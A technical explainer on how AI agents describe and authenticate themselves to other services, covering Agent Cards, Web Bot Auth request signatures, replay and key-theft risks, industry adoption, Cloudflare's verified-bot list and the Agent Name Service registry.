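If trips.example fetches the card directly from courier.example over TLS, the connection shows that the card came from that domain and that nobody changed it on the way. A signature is more useful when the card comes from a registry or someone's saved copy. It also helps if an intruder takes over Courier's web server, provided the private key is stored elsewhere and trips.example doesn't get the public key from that server.

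A signature also doesn't show that an agent has the skills its card lists, since Courier could sign a card that offers flights its agent can't book.

### Describing an agent to the sites it visits

An Agent Card helps trips.example send work to Courier's agent, but it is much less useful to hotel.example when Courier's agent visits its site and the hotel needs to know who sent it. A2A requires a card only from agents that accept tasks, and an agent that receives a request uses the caller's login to identify it.

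Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a separate description for automated visitors. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare and Kirazci at Amazon. Their Signature Agent Card is for operators that sign their web requests under Web Bot Auth, and Courier's might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://courier.example/bot",
  "client_name": "Courier Booking Agent",
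  "client_uri": "https://courier.example/about-the-agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:agents@courier.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://courier.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "expected-user-agent": "CourierBot/1.4",
    "rfc9309-product-token": "CourierBot",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "hotel booking",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
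  }
}
```

The first part gives the hotel the agent's name, a page about it, a contact address for problems, and the location of Courier's key directory. The `web_bot_auth` part describes how the agent behaves. It lists the User-Agent string Courier sends, the name site owners should use for it in robots.txt, and whether it obeys that file, which Courier does. If an operator doesn't say whether an agent obeys robots.txt, sites should assume that it doesn't. The `trigger` is "fetcher" for requests that a user started and "crawler" for scanning that no user started. Perplexity's dispute with Cloudflare was about this distinction. Courier's request rate is listed as an average of one per second and a maximum of five. The card can also list the URLs that the agent usually visits on a site and link to a file of its IP addresses.

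The hotel can check some of these entries against its own logs. If CourierBot sends fifty requests a second, or opens pages that robots.txt forbids, its declaration was false or something has gone wrong. The hotel can't check the stated purpose, because it doesn't see what Courier does with a page after downloading it. Guerreiro and colleagues tell recipients not to treat any of the entries "as verified behavior". A valid card shows only that whoever controls the address in `client_id` published it.

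The proposal is unfinished. Its latest version, from October 2026, is a personal draft by the three engineers, and the IETF has not adopted it. They have yet to settle a vocabulary for purposes or a format for rates, so "500 rps" and "Spikes during reindexing" are both acceptable rates, though software can make little use of the second. An agent is supposed to give its card's address in a header of each signed request, but it has to mark the address with a label that the main Web Bot Auth draft currently prohibits, so a website that follows only the main draft would ignore the address.

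Most of the first part of the card comes from OAuth, a system that lets one service act on a user's account at another without having the password. A client usually has to register with a login server before it can request access, which is impractical for an agent that visits thousands of unfamiliar services. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), another internet draft, removes that step. The client's identifier is a web address, and the login server fetches the client's details from it when needed. If hotel.example let guests log in through OAuth, its login server could fetch Courier's details from `https://courier.example/bot` the first time the agent appeared.

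An existing Client ID Metadata Document also counts as a Signature Agent Card, so Courier can use one file for both. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the software that fetches the file must refuse redirects and check that the `client_id` inside is identical to the address it requested. Someone who copies Courier's file to courier-bookings.example therefore has to replace the `client_id`, `https://courier.example/bot`, with the copy's own address, but can keep Courier's name and logo.

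The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to the tools or data it uses. In the November 2025 version, the two sides exchange descriptions when they connect. Each must send a name, a version number and the protocol features it supports, and may add a title, a short description and a web address. If the hotel offered its booking system as an MCP server, Courier's agent would give its name this way, and the hotel's server would then list its tools on request. The names are unsigned, so Courier's name proves as little here as in a User-Agent string. For servers that require an OAuth login, that version of MCP recommends Client ID Metadata Documents as a way for clients to identify themselves.

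| What the format can declare | A2A Agent Card | Signature Agent Card | Client ID Metadata Document | MCP descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Name and web page, optional | Web page, optional | Web page, optional | Web page, optional |
| Contact address | No | Optional | Optional | No |
| Skills or tools | Required | No | No | Tools, for servers that offer them |
| Purpose and request rate | No | Optional | No | No |
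| Public keys | Link in the signature, optional | Optional | Optional | No |

An operator like Courier, which accepts tasks from other agents and also visits websites, may well need both an Agent Card and a Signature Agent Card. A2A doesn't link the two, so the operator has to keep them consistent.

### Showing everyone the whole card, or only part of it

Anyone can read a public Agent Card, including competitors and attackers. Courier's card lists all the agent's skills, its address and the login system that protects it. That is harmless for a booking service that wants customers, but it would be riskier for a company whose agent has a skill called "approve supplier refunds", because an attacker could learn from the card which agent to target.

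A2A's built-in solution is a second, longer card. Courier sets `extendedAgentCard` to true under `capabilities` in its public card. A partner logs in, requests the extended card from Courier's server and receives a version that lists more skills. This is simple, but the partner needs an account with Courier first.

In *SD Agent*, Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) of Cisco propose a card that its holder can show in part. They call the format an SD-Card, for selective disclosure. The details here are from their February 2026 draft, which they have since replaced with a new one under another name. A registry checks the agent's identity, then issues and signs the card. Some fields are always visible, including the agent's name, description and version, the registry's name, an expiry date and a public key. The registry replaces the other fields, such as the skills and the provider, with digests,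 which are hashes of pieces of text. Nobody can work out the text from its digest, and any change to the text gives a different digest.

To hide Courier's provider field, the registry generates a long random string called a salt and puts it in a list with the field's name and value:

```
["<random salt>", "provider", {"organization": "Courier Travel Ltd", "url": "https://courier.example"}]
```

The registry encodes the list, computes its digest, and puts only the digest in the card before signing it. Courier receives the signed card and, separately, the list. If Courier wants the hotel to know who the provider is, it sends both. The hotel checks the registry's signature, computes the list's digest and looks for it in the card. If it is there, the registry signed a card with exactly this provider. If Courier doesn't send the list, the hotel sees a digest and can't tell what it stands for.

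Without the salt, the hotel could guess a hidden field by computing the digests for "Courier Travel Ltd" and a few hundred other travel companies and seeing which one matched. Each field needs its own salt because the hotel learns the salt of any field that Courier reveals, and could use a shared salt to guess the others. Nandakumar and Jennings describe a fresh salt for each field, but their worked examples use the same one throughout, and a developer who copied them would expose the hidden fields to guessing.

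Unlike an ordinary Agent Card, an SD-Card also protects against copying. When Courier presents the card, it signs a short statement with the private key that matches the public key in the card. The statement contains the time, the intended recipient and a digest of what Courier is presenting. Recipients must reject a statement that is more than five minutes old or addressed to someone else. The hotel therefore can't use Courier's card to pose as Courier at another hotel.

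Nandakumar and Jennings also want to stop recipients from tracking an agent by comparing the cards they have seen. Their design doesn't achieve this, because one of the always-visible fields is an identifier that has to stay the same on every card a registry issues for an agent. Two hotels that compared their cards would find the same identifier on both, whatever salts the registry had used.

This failure partly helps accountability, because a hotel that wants to build a record of an agent's bookings needs to recognise the agent when it returns. The draft's treatment of the provider field is more of a problem. Its suggested policy shows the public only the agent's name, description and skill names, and includes the provider only in cards for internal use. A hotel with no connection to Courier would receive a properly signed card that doesn't name a responsible company. It would have to ask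 the registry, and the draft leaves the details of how registries work to others.

The suggested policy doesn't quite fit the mechanism either, because the worked example has one digest for the whole list of skills. Courier can reveal the full descriptions or nothing. For Courier to show only the names, the registry would have to split the list into several digests or issue another card.

A2A's two cards are probably enough for most operators that deal with strangers. Courier could publish its company name and booking skill, and keep skills meant for particular partners in the extended card. An SD-Card makes more sense when a recipient wants a third party's signature and the operator has a good reason to withhold some of what that party signed. In both cases the agent still has to refuse unauthorized requests, since leaving a skill off a card doesn't stop anyone from asking for it.

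### Where published cards go wrong

Cards go out of date easily because operators write them separately from the agent's own code. A2A itself made many descriptions obsolete when it moved the card from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json` in July 2025, and Nandakumar and Jennings still used the old address in their draft seven months later. An A2A card has no standard field for an issue date or an expiry date, so a client can't tell from the card how old it is. A signature doesn't help, because an old card still passes verification until the operator retires the key. Someone could therefore send trips.example a genuine card from last year that lists an address Courier has since given up. An SD-Card avoids this problem because it has an expiry date.

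An operator might not sign its card, or the client might not check it. Ghumare calls an unverified card "a URL a stranger chose for you" and recommends that developers implement client-side checking first. Courier can't make trips.example check its card. If trips.example accepts unsigned cards, an attacker who has altered Courier's card can get it accepted by deleting the signature.

Skills are harder to get right, because A2A has no shared vocabulary for them. For example, "travel assistance" may include payment at one company but only suggestions at another. A client has to use an AI model or its own table of agents to match its task to these descriptions. Ghumare compares the example requests in a card to product copy, since other agents read them when deciding where to send work. An operator therefore has a reason to describe its agent's skills generously, and nothing in the Agent Card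 format discourages this. A precise description should at least reduce honest misunderstandings. According to Courier's card, the agent books one room, for given dates, up to a maximum total price, so a client booking for a party of twelve can rule it out.

Claims about protocol features are easy to test. If a card lists push notifications, a client can request one and see whether it arrives. The A2A Inspector, a tool from the A2A project, connects to an agent, shows the raw messages and reports errors in the card. But a card can pass inspection even if the agent regularly books the wrong dates, and trips.example can't practically make a hundred real bookings to find out. However, trips.example can check the bookings it does make if the card commits the agent to a result that a third party can confirm. Courier's card commits it to providing the hotel's own booking reference, so trips.example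 can call the hotel and confirm the booking with that reference.

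## Signing and checking an agent's web requests

An Agent Card describes Courier's agent, but it doesn't show hotel.example that a particular booking request came from that agent. Courier can show this by signing each request under Web Bot Auth, and the hotel can check the signature against Courier's key directory.

Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, announced the first two Web Bot Auth drafts on 15 May 2025 (Meunier, 2025). The drafts built on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing parts of web requests and responses, which the IETF had published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. That standard leaves many choices open, such as what to sign and where to find the key, and Web Bot Auth settles them for automated visitors. Companies started using it within months, but the IETF moved more slowly. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the IETF approved a working group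 in October 2025 and that the group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026. The version from that date is the latest and may still change.

Signing a request is useful even over TLS, because many sites sit behind a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers end the visitor's TLS connection and open a new one to the site. According to the IETF's *Signing HTTP Messages* (2020), an early draft of RFC 9421, TLS can't guarantee in such cases that the site receives the message the client sent. A signature inside the request passes through the intermediary with it.

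### One signed request

The draft includes test vectors, which are worked examples that developers use to test their software. In one of them, a client that publishes its keys at signature-agent.test visits example.com, so signature-agent.test has Courier's role and example.com the hotel's. The client signs with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, and adds three headers to its request:

```
Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"
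Signature-Input: sig2=(<list of what is signed>);<settings>
Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj6au3YgAMQL/RzmUlZE8QZLIaXGRpw985hWnwPfMxT228NMk6ehRS1PSl4e8PhbNZACSanGdhEwYCCg==:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the address where the client publishes its keys, and `Signature` contains the signature itself. `Signature-Input` is one long line in a real request, with these entries in this order:

| Entry | Value in the test vector | Meaning |
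|---|---|---|
| List of what is signed | `"@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2"` | The name of the site the client is visiting (`@authority`) and the `Signature-Agent` address |
| `created` | `1735689600` | Midnight UTC on 1 January 2025, counted in seconds from the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | `poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U` | Which key to use |
| `alg` | `ed25519` | The signature algorithm |
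| `expires` | `4889289600` | A date in December 2124, counted in the same way |
| `nonce` | `n9p433xm+NJ3ph3upfBIGmsuwHw387YV7Q/F+6BSpGCVjYCqQw6rznNA8PVVLySrAWsv0hQtFioQb6E1YsauiA==` | An optional random string that should never appear twice |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | Stops anyone from reusing a signature that the client made for some other purpose |

Meunier and Major gave the example a distant expiry date so that it would keep working, but they recommend a limit of 24 hours for real requests.

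To produce the signature, the client first writes out a text called the signature base:

```
"@authority": example.com
"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"
"@signature-params": <the whole value of Signature-Input after "sig2=">>
```

The client signs these three lines with its private key. The settings are part of the signed text, so nobody can extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature. The signed text doesn't include the page the client requested.

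Developers should copy this example's method but use matching labels. The draft requires a signature and its `Signature-Agent` address to have the same label, but the example labels the signature `sig2` and the address `agent2`.

The `keyid` is a thumbprint, a hash of the public key. The client's software writes the essential parts of the key in a fixed order:

```
{"crv":"Ed25519","kty":"OKP","x":"JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs"}
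```

It then computes a SHA-256 hash of this line and encodes it in web-safe characters, which gives the string that begins `poqkLGiy`. Anyone who has the public key can repeat the calculation, so an operator can't give its key another key's thumbprint.

### The key directory

The client's key directory is at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` on its domain. For the test vector, it contains:

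```
{"keys":[{
  "kty":"OKP",
  "crv":"Ed25519",
  "kid":"poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x":"JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "use":"sig"
}]}
```

The `x` field is the public key and `kid` is its thumbprint. Another sample directory in the draft has the same public key but a different `kid`, which must be a mistake because a key can have only one thumbprint. If an operator made the same mistake, websites might never match its signatures to its key.

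That other sample also includes two useful options: start and end dates for the key, set 30 days apart, and the server instruction `max-age=86400`, which lets a website reuse its saved copy of the directory for 86,400 seconds (24 hours).

Web Bot Auth identifies a client by the address of its key directory rather than by a key. Courier can add a new key to the directory, use both for a while and then remove the old one, and the hotel's record of eleven bookings and no unpaid bills still applies. If the hotel had kept that record under the key, it would have to start a new record when Courier changed keys.

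Courier can also point to a key file elsewhere on its site or to its Client ID Metadata Document. These addresses give the hotel slightly less information about who published the file. TLS shows which domain served it, but on a platform that hosts many customers' pages, one of the customers may have put it there. Internet standards, by contrast, reserve the well-known path for whoever runs the domain.

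### How the hotel checks a request

When a signed request arrives from Courier's agent, the hotel's software goes through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers and ignores any signature without the tag `web-bot-auth`. If it can't make sense of the headers, it may return an error.
2. It compares `created` and `expires` with its own clock.
3. It checks that the signature covers the `Signature-Agent` address, then looks among its saved keys for one that has this `keyid` and came from this address.
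4. If it has no such key, it fetches the directory from courier.example over TLS and saves a copy for as long as Courier's server allows.
5. It writes out the signature base from the request it received and tests the signature against it with the public key.

The last step detects a request that someone has redirected to another site. If a fraudster copies the headers from a request to hotel.example and sends them to pension.example, the software at pension.example puts its own domain name on the `@authority` line, so the signature fails verification.

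In step 4, the hotel's server opens an address chosen by a stranger, which an attacker could abuse. The address might belong to a machine inside the hotel's network, or to a server that sends an enormous file or replies very slowly. Meunier and Major therefore tell sites to refuse private network addresses and to limit the file size, the number of keys and the waiting time. Redirects count as failures. Courier has to keep the directory open to automated visitors, because its own bot protection could otherwise block the software that checks its signatures.

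The draft distinguishes three outcomes:

| What the hotel finds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The signature fits, it hasn't expired, and the key is in Courier's directory | Verified |
| The signature doesn't fit the request, or it has expired | Invalid |
| Courier's directory doesn't load, and the hotel has no saved copy | Unverified |
| Courier's directory loads but doesn't list the key | Unverified |

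An unverified request may well be genuine. If Courier's web server goes down for an hour, every hotel whose saved copy expires in that time gets the "unverified" outcome for every request from Courier. Meunier and Major recommend treating this outcome as one signal among several and falling back on older checks such as IP addresses. A request without a signature has no outcome, and in their view it gives the hotel no information about the sender.

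Sites should also treat the two unverified cases in the table differently when updating their saved keys. If the directory loads without the key, the hotel should delete its saved copy, because the directory is newer evidence. If the directory fails to load, the hotel should keep its saved keys, because otherwise a short outage at Courier would lead sites everywhere to delete Courier's keys.

Fetching a directory for the first time delays the reply. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site can answer urgent requests immediately, check the signature before it expires, and apply any penalty to the sender's later requests. The hotel could safely do this for a page of room prices, but it would be a poor way to handle a booking, since the hotel might confirm the room before discovering that the signature was invalid.

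### Why the hotel must look up the address and key together

Storing public keys under their thumbprints alone would let a fraudster pose as Courier without stealing anything. A developer might reasonably choose this design because no two keys share a thumbprint.

Suppose the fraudster owns scraper.example, publishes a key there and sends the hotel an honestly signed request. The hotel fetches the directory and saves the key. The fraudster then signs another request with the same key, but writes `https://courier.example` in the `Signature-Agent` header. The signature covers that false address and is still valid, because the fraudster wrote it before signing. The hotel's software finds the thumbprint among its saved keys, the test succeeds, and the hotel records the request under Courier's name.

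Courier can't detect this or stop it. The hotel already has a key with the right thumbprint, so it never opens Courier's directory, and any change Courier makes there has no effect.

The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and key together. The hotel has saved the fraudster's key under scraper.example but not under courier.example, so it fetches Courier's directory, doesn't find the key there, and treats the request as unverified.

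According to the minutes of a November 2025 IETF meeting (IETF, 2025), Jonathan Hoyland raised the related problem that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address. Scraper.example could copy Courier's key into its directory and try to take credit for Courier's good record. The current draft prevents this too, because Courier's signatures cover the address courier.example and scraper.example can't make new ones without Courier's private key. Cloudflare's instructions for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, add another safeguard by requiring operators to sign the directory itself with every key they want Cloudflare to use. Someone who has copied only the public keys can't do this.

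### What a verified request proves

If the hotel verifies a request from courier.example, it knows that the covered parts of the request were signed by someone with a private key matching a public key in Courier's directory. Meunier and Major state that this reveals nothing about who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

An operator with a bad record can also start again under a new domain. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

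Some requests pass through two companies. Courier might rent its browsers from a firm such as Browserbase, the company that Perplexity brought into its dispute with Cloudflare. Courier can sign the request first, and the browser company can then sign the request it forwards, together with Courier's signature and everything that signature covers. The hotel checks the two signatures separately. If both are valid, it knows that the browser company forwarded a request with Courier's signature on it, but not that Courier gave the browser company permission to act for it. If both companies had signed the disputed traffic this way, Cloudflare could have avoided much of its guesswork about who had sent it.

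### Copied signatures

Anyone who can read a signed request can copy its signature, including the company that hosts the hotel's website, a proxy (a server that passes on the agent's traffic) and an intruder who gets into the hotel's logs. Sending a copied signature again is called a replay attack.

The signature in the test vector covers only the site's name and the key address. Suppose Courier signs its requests this way and sets each signature to expire after 24 hours, the recommended maximum. At 9:00 its agent opens the hotel's home page. At 9:05 an attacker copies the three headers and attaches them to a booking for the €900 suite. The signature base doesn't include the page or the booking details, so the hotel's software writes out the same text and verifies the request. The headers keep working until 9:00 the next day, so at one request per second the attacker could send 86,100 requests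 in Courier's name.

Cloudflare advises operators that a one-minute lifetime is often sufficient. With that limit, the headers copied at 9:05 would already be useless, but an attacker ready within five seconds could still send 55 requests.

Courier can also sign more of the request, which limits what a copied signature is good for:

| What Courier signs | What else a copy works for |
|---|---|
| Site name | Any page, method or content on that site |
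| Site name, method and path | The same method and page, with a different query string or content |
| Method, full address and a digest of the content | Only the identical request |

The method is the type of request, usually GET to fetch a page or POST to submit something. The query string is the part of an address after a question mark, where a booking site might put the dates. To cover the content, known as the body, Courier puts a hash of it in a header called `Content-Digest` and signs that header. For a booking, its signature base could look like this:

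```
"@method": POST
"@target-uri": https://hotel.example/booking/
"content-digest": sha-256=:<hash of the booking details>:
"signature-agent";key="courier": "https://courier.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@target-uri" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="courier");created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;keyid="<thumbprint>";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

Someone who copied this signature could not change the room or the price, and would have only 60 seconds to use it.

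Signatures used in practice have been looser. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison published the headers from a visit by OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The signature covered the site name, method and path, and expired after an hour. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a POST request whose signature had the same coverage and lifetime. Until that signature expired, anyone who obtained the request's headers could have submitted different content to the same page in ChatGPT's name.

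Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and an agent that signs the content must have all of it ready before it starts sending. Cloudflare warns operators to sign a digest only if nothing could alter the message on its way to Cloudflare's network. These are good reasons not to require a digest for every request, but it makes sense to sign one for a booking or a payment, because the content is short and a replay would do more damage.

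Even an identical copy of a request can do harm, since the hotel might book two rooms instead of one. A nonce can prevent this if the hotel records every nonce it receives and rejects repeats. All the hotel's servers have to share that record, or an attacker could send the copy to a server that hasn't recorded the nonce. The draft leaves this to each site. Cloudflare recommends that operators include a nonce but doesn't check it, so on its network a short signature lifetime is the main protection against replays.

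### Stolen keys

A thief who has Courier's private key can sign any request with a fresh `created` time. Courier can only remove the key from its directory and publish a new one. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so Courier can't notify other sites that the stolen key is no longer good.

Suppose the hotel fetches Courier's directory at 11:59 on Monday, and the server allows it to reuse the copy for 86,400 seconds (24 hours), as in the draft's example. Courier discovers the theft at noon and immediately removes the key, but the hotel keeps accepting the thief's signatures until 11:59 on Tuesday. Other sites stop accepting them at different times, depending on when they last fetched the directory.

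Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help against copied signatures, but a thief with the private key can make a new signature every minute.

Courier could reduce the delay by letting sites reuse the directory for only five minutes, but each busy site would then fetch it up to 288 times a day instead of once. If Courier's agents regularly visited 10,000 sites, its server would answer up to 2.88 million fetches a day. A one-hour limit would lower that maximum to 240,000 and seems a sensible compromise for an agent that spends money.

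A thief might also gain time by taking Courier's directory offline. Sites are supposed to keep their saved keys when a directory fails to load, and the draft doesn't limit how long. Limiting each key to a fixed period, such as the 30 days in the sample directory, would reduce the damage if sites enforced it.

### Binding a signature to one connection

Patton and Hoyland, two Cloudflare engineers, think ordinary message signatures leave too much room for replays. Patton (2025) wrote to the IETF's HTTP group that the mechanism "may be insufficient" for Web Bot Auth. He and Hoyland were mainly concerned about websites that use two hosting providers at once, which is common.

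Suppose hotel.example uses providers A and B. Courier's agent sends a signed request to A, which ends the TLS connection and can read the whole request. If A is dishonest, it can send the same request to B, and B will accept it as Courier's. *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, by Hoyland and Patton, points out that a nonce doesn't prevent this, because the providers don't share records of the nonces they have seen, and A would lie about its own records anyway. The paper gives the example of a site that charges bots $0.02 per request. A provider that replayed Courier's request 50,000 times would add $1,000 to Courier's bill.

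*HTTP Signature Component for TLS Channel Binding* (Hoyland and Patton, 2025) proposes adding a line called `@ekm` to the signature base. The two ends of a TLS connection share secret keys, and each can use them to derive a string that nobody else knows. The agent includes this string in the text it signs, and the server derives its own copy to check the signature. Provider A's connection to B has different keys and therefore a different string, so the replayed request fails.

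The same property also breaks honest traffic when a proxy ends the agent's TLS connection. The agent shares one string with the proxy, and the proxy shares another with the website, so the signature fails the website's check. Hoyland and Patton had no solution for this. Much web software also hides the details of the TLS connection from the program that signs the request, and an agent cannot know in advance whether a site supports `@ekm`.

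Benjamin (2025), of the Chromium browser project, objected that the combination made little sense. HTTP Message Signatures are complicated because they have to survive changes that intermediaries make to a request. A signature tied to one connection can't pass through an intermediary anyway, so the complexity is wasted. He suggested RFC 9729, a simpler standard that signs a value from the connection itself. Patton agreed that it would provide the security he wanted, but replied that the working group was already leaning towards RFC 9421, partly because it works with proxies. He thought an optional addition was the easiest way to help those who didn't need proxies. Campbell (2025), of the login company Ping Identity, asked what had happened to an earlier idea of having the agent present its own TLS certificate.

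Benjamin's objection is hard to answer on technical grounds, and Patton didn't really try to. The proposal expired in April 2026, and the September draft doesn't include it. The omission matters little for most visits, since a second request for a page of room prices costs the hotel almost nothing. It would matter more if sites started using signatures to charge agents for each request.

### Objections to signing at all

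At the IETF meeting where Hoyland and Patton were due to present their idea, several participants questioned the whole project. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals to discuss what problem the group was trying to solve. Alissa Cooper asked whether website operators care who runs a bot or only how it behaves, and thought identity was a poor substitute for behaviour. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, using a bot to see the prices a shop offers to an anonymous person. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices. He also feared that signatures would mostly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies.

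Eric Rescorla wanted the group to concentrate on protecting sites from heavy traffic, without distinguishing one bot from another. He later wrote a rival draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, with Richard Barnes of Cisco. The IETF lists it as a system for admitting wanted bots and limiting their request rates without linking requests to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) gave the two proposals 40 minutes each at its July meeting, about six weeks before the group adopted Web Bot Auth. An anonymous system could protect the hotel's server from overload, but it would be less useful after a disputed booking, when the hotel needs to know whom to contact.

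### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI was an early adopter. The bot-detection company DataDome dates OpenAI's first signed requests to 25 July 2025, ten weeks after Meunier's announcement. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work signs its requests and gives `https://chatgpt.com` as its address.

Google has been more cautious and still calls its use of the protocol experimental. It published its instructions on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. It signs only some requests from Google-Agent, its name for AI agents that run on its servers, so a hotel that rejected every unsigned Google-Agent request would turn away genuine ones. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and domain names as well.

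Amazon signs the browser traffic of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running other companies' agents. Rijo reports that all customers share one key for now, although Amazon plans to give them separate ones. The hotel can therefore tell from a valid signature that a request came from Amazon's service, but not which customer's agent sent it. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the hotel can't use the signature to block that customer alone.

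Meta appears to have started signing requests around 12 October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on some requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from one of Meta's crawlers. Meta hadn't announced the change, and its documentation still described only checks based on IP addresses. Segura gave no figures but called the number of signed requests relatively small.

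Most websites leave the checking to a company that already filters their traffic. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome does so for its customers. *web-bot-auth*, an online guide to the protocol, also lists the hosting company Vercel and, since November 2025, Amazon's web firewall. A site can also check signatures itself. The ticket seller SeatGeek published *kong chatgpt validator*, a plugin that checks requests that carry ChatGPT's signature headers and lets all others through unchanged. It catches forged signatures but not bots that copy only ChatGPT's User-Agent string.

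Meunier and Major wanted the protocol to work between parties with no previous relationship, but Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their requests as verified. If hotel.example relies on Cloudflare, Courier has to register with Cloudflare before its requests count as verified, even if its signatures are valid.

Courier also has to decide which version of the `Signature-Agent` header to send:

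```
Signature-Agent: "https://courier.example"
Signature-Agent: courier="https://courier.example"
```

The line without a label follows older drafts, and OpenAI uses that form. The September draft requires the label, and Google includes one. But according to Cloudflare's documentation from 27 August 2026, its network fails to verify requests with a label. Taken literally, this means Cloudflare can't verify Google's signed requests unless it makes an exception for them. Courier would probably do best to send the older form for now, which the September draft allows sites to accept, and switch when Cloudflare does. This would break the current rules for signers.

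## Linking the declaration to an operator and a user

hotel.example can use a valid signature to trace the agent to the domain courier.example. The hotel still doesn't know whether the agent is run by a company it could call or bill, or whether the agent has a customer who wants the room.

The hotel can find the operator through a list curated by a company, a registry of agent names, credentials the agent carries, or an open register on a blockchain. These options differ in who checks what, how much they cost the operator, and who can remove an entry.

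### Cloudflare's list of verified bots

An operator applies to join Cloudflare's list by filling in a form. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions. The bot must identify itself in a way that Cloudflare can check, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent string, or reverse DNS. It must also obey robots.txt, keep to reasonable request rates and not evade site owners' rules. The documentation lists no fee and no requirement to prove a legal name, so the hotel learns that Cloudflare recognises CourierBot, but not which company it could sue.

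Cloudflare designed its list of verified bots for bots that one company runs for its own purposes, so agents that take orders from thousands of customers didn't fit. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a separate class for them called signed agents. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, the first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own browser rental service also joined this class, because its customers decide where the browsers go. A security scanner that runs on the same service could still be a verified bot, since one team directs all its traffic and it has its own signature.

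In July 2026 Cloudflare merged the two classes and began labelling each entry "direct" or "intermediary". Courier's agent would be an intermediary, because Courier runs the software but its customers start each booking. Cloudflare warns that a site may trust an intermediary's operator but not every customer who uses the agent.

Cloudflare alone decides whom to remove from the list. Its reasons include traffic that doesn't match the declared purpose, unannounced IP addresses and unpatched vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's dashboard doesn't show why an application failed, so the operator has to ask customer support. The list's documentation isn't always current. The July 2026 edition gives Perplexity-User as an example of a verified AI assistant, although Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list in August 2025. Perplexity may have been reinstated since then, but the same page also mentions Google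 Bard, a name that Google dropped in 2024.

A check on admission is also weak evidence of how a bot will behave a year later. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) announced a system that keeps testing whether listed bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a busy server signals them to. This ongoing testing is the list's main advantage over the alternatives, since Cloudflare sees enough traffic to notice when a bot doesn't behave as its operator promised.

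### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed registry in which each agent's name contains its domain and version number. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how an operator registers. For Courier, the steps would be:

1. Courier sends a registration authority its domain, the agent's version number, at least one address where the agent accepts requests, and a request for a certificate.
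2. The authority gives Courier a random value to place in its DNS records or on its website. If the value appears there, Courier controls the domain.
3. Courier receives two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for courier.example. The other, from a private certificate authority, covers the agent's full name, `ans://v1.4.0.courier.example`.
4. The authority prepares DNS records for the agent, and Courier publishes them.
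5. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed.

GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes the same sequence for its own service. GoDaddy automates the domain check and the DNS records for domains registered with it, while operators with domains elsewhere publish the records themselves.

A client can choose how much to check. At the lowest level, "bronze", it checks only the certificates. For "silver" it also compares them with a fingerprint in the DNS, and for "gold" it looks for the registration in the log. Every change to the agent's software, even a one-line fix, needs a new version number and a new registration. Courtney and colleagues therefore propose a toolkit that does all the steps with one command.

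The example given to explain why agents need ANS is a payment agent that is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid website certificate for it. But the minimum ANS registration wouldn't stop this attack. The attacker controls the lookalike domain, so the authority would register it, the log would record the registration, and even a "gold" check would succeed.

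The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), made the registration authority responsible for validating the legal entity that registers an agent, but the 2026 version makes proof of an organisation optional. Courier can use a certificate that names the company, or add the company's Legal Entity Identifier, a code from an international register of organisations. These codes are public and an impostor can copy one, so a code helps only if somebody checks that it belongs to the registrant.

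The registration authority can revoke an entry, and must do so if control of the domain changes. It repeats the domain check at every renewal and new version, and a monitoring service watches the domain's public registration record. If a different provider registers a version under the same domain, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. This protects the hotel if Courier sells its domain, but a thief who took over Courier's DNS could also get the genuine agent revoked, although the log would show when it happened.

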